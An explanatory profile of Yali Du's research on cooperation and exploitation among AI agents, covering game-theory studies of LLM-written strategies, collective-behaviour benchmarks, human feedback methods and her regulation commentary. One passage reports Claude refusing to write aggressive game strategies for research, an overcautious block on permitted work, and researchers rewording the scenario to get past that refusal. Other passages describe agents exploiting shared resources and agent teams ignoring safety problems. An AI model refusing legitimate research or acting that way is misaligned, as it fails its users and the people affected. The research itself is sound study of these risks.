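Du made her clearest public statement about the dangers of AI in May 2025, when she won her grant from the AI Security Institute. She said that driverless cars and AI-planned streets would make encounters between AI agents inevitable, but that "without a robust understanding of how they interact, deployment could potentially be dangerous" (King's College London, *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition*, 2025).

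### When AI agents meet

Du's example was two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. If both are too considerate, each waits for the other and they block the traffic. If both care only about getting their own passenger there quickly, they crash. With made-up payoffs, each car's choice looks like this:

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | 1 |
| Go | 2 | −10 |

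Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice here is the opposite of the other car's. Suppose both cars run the same software, have no way to tell which should go first, and each go with probability p. The average payoff is p for yielding and 2(1 − p) − 10p for going. These are equal when p is 2/13, or about 15%. Going has the higher payoff below that point and yielding has the higher payoff above it, so cars that each maximize their own payoff would settle there. They would crash in about 2% of encounters and both wait in 72%. A priority rule would prevent both outcomes. Programming the cars to yield more often would only replace crashes with blocked roads, so a benchmark that simply counted cooperative acts would be a poor measure of safety. Du said researchers needed data on how likely each outcome is.

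Her funded project, "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents", is about whether widely used generative models cooperate with or exploit one another. It is one of 20 projects that the UK AI Security Institute chose from over 300 applications. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists each grant as up to £200,000 for about a year's work. The "up to £400,000" in the King's announcement covers both her project and one led by Caitlin Bentley on how maritime operators can keep their skills as AI takes over more of their work.

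Richard Willis joined the project as a postdoc in June 2025. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis gave a more everyday example. An AI assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment could take the earliest slot, or leave it for someone who may be more seriously ill. Willis worried that competition would push developers to build assistants that put their own users first, and promised a set of tests that developers could run on their models.

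Du and Willis had tried out the approach before the grant. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier example, where two cooperators earn 3 each. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so players could respond to each other. The researchers asked a language model for a complete strategy in words, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into a program. They chose this over asking for each move because models that play move by move often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them. Having a complete strategy also lets people inspect it before they use it.

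ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded by newer models, wrote the strategies. For each of three prompting styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. In one style, the researchers asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. In another, they disguised the game as a story. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

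They then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12 players. After every player had met every other, the program replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. It repeated this until only one attitude was left. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with the aggressive attitude. "Noise" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

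| Strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, rewritten | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewritten | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

These results are fairly reassuring. Aggression beat chance only once, by 37% to 33%, which is within the random variation expected from 100 runs. The neutral strategies also behaved much like the cooperative ones, so both models tended towards cooperation unless asked for aggression. The main warning sign was ChatGPT-4o's 66%. Against an aggressive opponent, its aggressive strategies scored 1.81 per round and its cooperative ones 1.55, so strategies that stayed aggressive scored higher once aggression was common.

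Willis and colleagues were also concerned that rewriting made aggressive strategies more successful. After rewriting, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.57 per round against cooperators, up from 2.09. But this was largely because they cooperated more, and the cooperators' earnings also rose, from 1.55 to 2.53. The rewritten strategies therefore do not seem more dangerous.

### From pairs to crowds

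The follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was much less reassuring. With it, the team released the kind of test suite that Willis had promised. Du is the senior author. The paper appears to result from the funded project, although it credits only the EPSRC, which helped run the selection for the institute's grants.

The motivating example is an online service that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can serve its user best by sending as many requests as possible, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. Programs collecting training data for language models have already overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites in a similar way.

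The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and all three companies have since released newer generations. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, half of them after a request to be selfish and half after a request to act for the collective good. Players chose between two actions for 20 rounds and saw only how many players had cooperated in the round before. There were three games:

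- **Public goods.** Each player can keep 1 or contribute it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Any contributions beyond that are wasted.
- **Shared resource.** Players harvest a stock that grows back if they are restrained. If everyone takes as much as possible from a full stock, it is gone after one round.

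In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, although everyone would still be better off if all contributed, getting 2 instead of 1. Punishing a free rider is also harder than in a two-player game, because a player who stops contributing in response hurts everyone else as well.

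Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to see which strategies would spread. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. The pressure to copy success was moderate. Even the largest possible difference in results raised the chance of copying only from 50% to 73%. The table shows the populations after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in a game and 100% at the highest.

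| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective" | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing "collective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them contained only cooperators, who then earned more than most other users and attracted imitators. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four contains only cooperators, but almost no groups of 64 do.

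The collective risk game has the same problem as the two cars. GPT-5.4 Mini's "collective" strategies contributed 91% of the time, averaged over every possible history of a short four-player game, though contributions from half the players would have been enough to prevent disaster. A selfish newcomer could therefore contribute nothing without causing a disaster, and would earn more than the others.

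The models also differed in ways that a test of a single agent would miss. Gemini's strategies managed the shared resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64, even an all-"collective" group reached only half the possible welfare.

This supports Du's warning when groups are large and anonymous, there is no communication, and users copy whatever works best. Real services can identify and limit heavy users, and Willis and colleagues recommend using reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do. They also told the models which attitude to take, so the results do not show how selfish an assistant would be without that instruction.

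*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between agents that could talk to one another. Du was one of many contestants credited with notable contributions, and was not an organiser. Contestants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory, but did not have to supply the model, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. Their agents then entered simulated situations described in text, including haggling and workers' collective action. The final scenarios were new to the agents. In some, copies of an agent formed the majority, which tested whether their cooperation could survive a few uncooperative players. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to work out the local customs.

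Some agents negotiated moderately well, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm, skills a group would need to deal with free riders. The contest took place in 2024, so its results may be a poor guide to current models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) gives Du's claim further support. It studied agents whose users were competing for shared resources. Across four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. The paper criticises earlier research on shared resources for measuring payoffs in games instead of results that matter to a user, an objection that also applies to both of Willis's studies. Using a single agent would not always be practical, for example when the agents belong to rival companies.

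Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a danger that Du's example leaves out. Teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, even though the agents shared a goal and developers had trained each one to behave safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often. Asking them to criticise one another did not reliably help, but putting one in charge of safety did. Du had attributed the risk to a lack of "give and take" between systems that each pursue their own objective. These teams had no such conflict, so a benchmark that only distinguishes cooperation from exploitation could miss this kind of failure.

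### Users and other people

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users, or the people it affects, want. In her 2024 talk at MBZUAI, Du described the "agent alignment problem". She said an agent should act in line with its user's intentions and adapt when circumstances change, and that its designers also have to consider the norms, expectations and values of the groups it affects. In her 2025 talk at UCL ELLIS, she gave the arrival of unfamiliar agents as an example of changed circumstances.

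These aims can conflict. A user may want the earliest doctor's appointment, but booking it may delay care for a sicker patient. Du also warned at MBZUAI that agents with limited feedback can settle into stable patterns that people did not expect. For example, warehouse robots rewarded only for deliveries might learn to crowd human workers out of the busiest aisle. No robot would gain by changing its behaviour, so more training on the same reward would not solve the problem.

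Better feedback is one possible remedy. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a person correct a team of agents in ordinary language during training. Du wrote the paper with her student Ziyan Wang and two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The agents practise for a while, then pause and produce videos of their behaviour. A person watches and comments, and a language model works out which agent each comment is about and turns it into an extra reward. The agents then resume training. They pause at most five times, to limit the work for people.

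The researchers tested the method in a version of Overcooked where agents make salads. One sample comment is that "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". The language model chooses from a set of reward templates, in this case one based on distance, and fills in the details:

R = −‖position of red chef − position of onion‖

If the chef is 3 squares across and 4 squares down from the onion, the distance is 5 and the extra reward is −5. Moving one square closer horizontally raises the reward to about −4.5. The chef therefore gets useful feedback at every step, long before the team completes a salad. The kitchen's original reward still counts. Without it, a chef could score well by standing next to the onion and never picking it up.

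"Mixed quality" in the paper's title refers to human advice, some of which is bad. Each extra reward has a weight that declines over time and changes with the team's performance, so an unhelpful comment should gradually lose influence. Wang and colleagues reported that the method consistently outperformed strong alternatives across kitchens of varying difficulty.

Performance here means the reward for making salads in the kitchen. That reward is a sensible test for bad cooking advice, but a poor way to judge values. If someone asked the chefs to keep out of a colleague's way and doing so slowed the chefs down, the method could treat the request as bad advice. M3HF is therefore better suited to helping people explain how to do a task than to settling what the task should be. It also has no procedure for weighing the wishes of people who are affected but don't give feedback.

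In April 2023, visitors to an exhibition described in King's College London's *Bringing the Human to the Artificial* (2023) could make onion soup in Overcooked with one of the lab's AI agents, which had learned to coordinate with people without using any human data. Du led the exhibit with Wang and Xingzhou Lou. In November 2025, she gave a short talk at the Alan Turing Institute, listed by the Isaac Newton Institute as *From Human Knowledge to Cooperative AI* (2025).

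Du had worked more directly on moral choices in text-based games. The lab's news page at King's College London lists a paper on the trade-off between morality and progress in such games, accepted in January 2023, and another on a "morality aware agent", accepted that December. For example, if a game awards 10 points for stealing a lamp and the agent's designers subtract fewer than 10 for theft, the agent still gains by stealing. If the penalty is very high, the agent may refuse to take anything, including objects it needs and is entitled to use. This work predates the lab's experiments with groups of LLM agents and addresses a different question, whether one agent will do wrong to make progress even when no other agent is competing with it.

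### Regulation and public advice

After OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Du collaborated on an article in The Conversation, *Turmoil at OpenAI shows we must address whether AI developers can regulate themselves*. King's College London's *News tracker* (2024) dates the article to 1 December 2023.

The article discusses whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves when their own senior staff disagree about how to develop AI. It argues for stronger and broader rules, but acknowledges that outside regulators have little time to anticipate problems because a language model can go quickly from research to public use. They also need expertise and expensive computing to oversee the technology. For harms that originate in training data, the article suggests that regulators may do better to focus on early research and training. One of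 its examples is a hiring algorithm that Amazon reportedly abandoned because it penalised women, apparently after learning from data about mostly male candidates.

It also argues that the standard for a "safe enough" system should depend on the use, with stricter requirements in areas such as criminal justice and hiring, but it does not set a threshold or propose a specific law. It mainly discusses the dangers of individual models, including bias, leaks of private data and hidden instructions that make a model misbehave. Her 2025 project would extend the search for safety standards to interactions between models.

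According to the lab's news page, Du also sat on a board for the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in 2023 and contributed to a briefing on how AI works, how people can use it and what concerns it raises. The office writes impartial briefings for members of both houses of Parliament, so readers can't infer her own opinions from it.

Du gives no view in her article for The Conversation, her talk abstracts or her comments on the grant on whether AI could cause human extinction or when it might match human abilities. Her warning about deployment was about systems such as driverless cars and smart traffic lights, and does not imply a view on either question.
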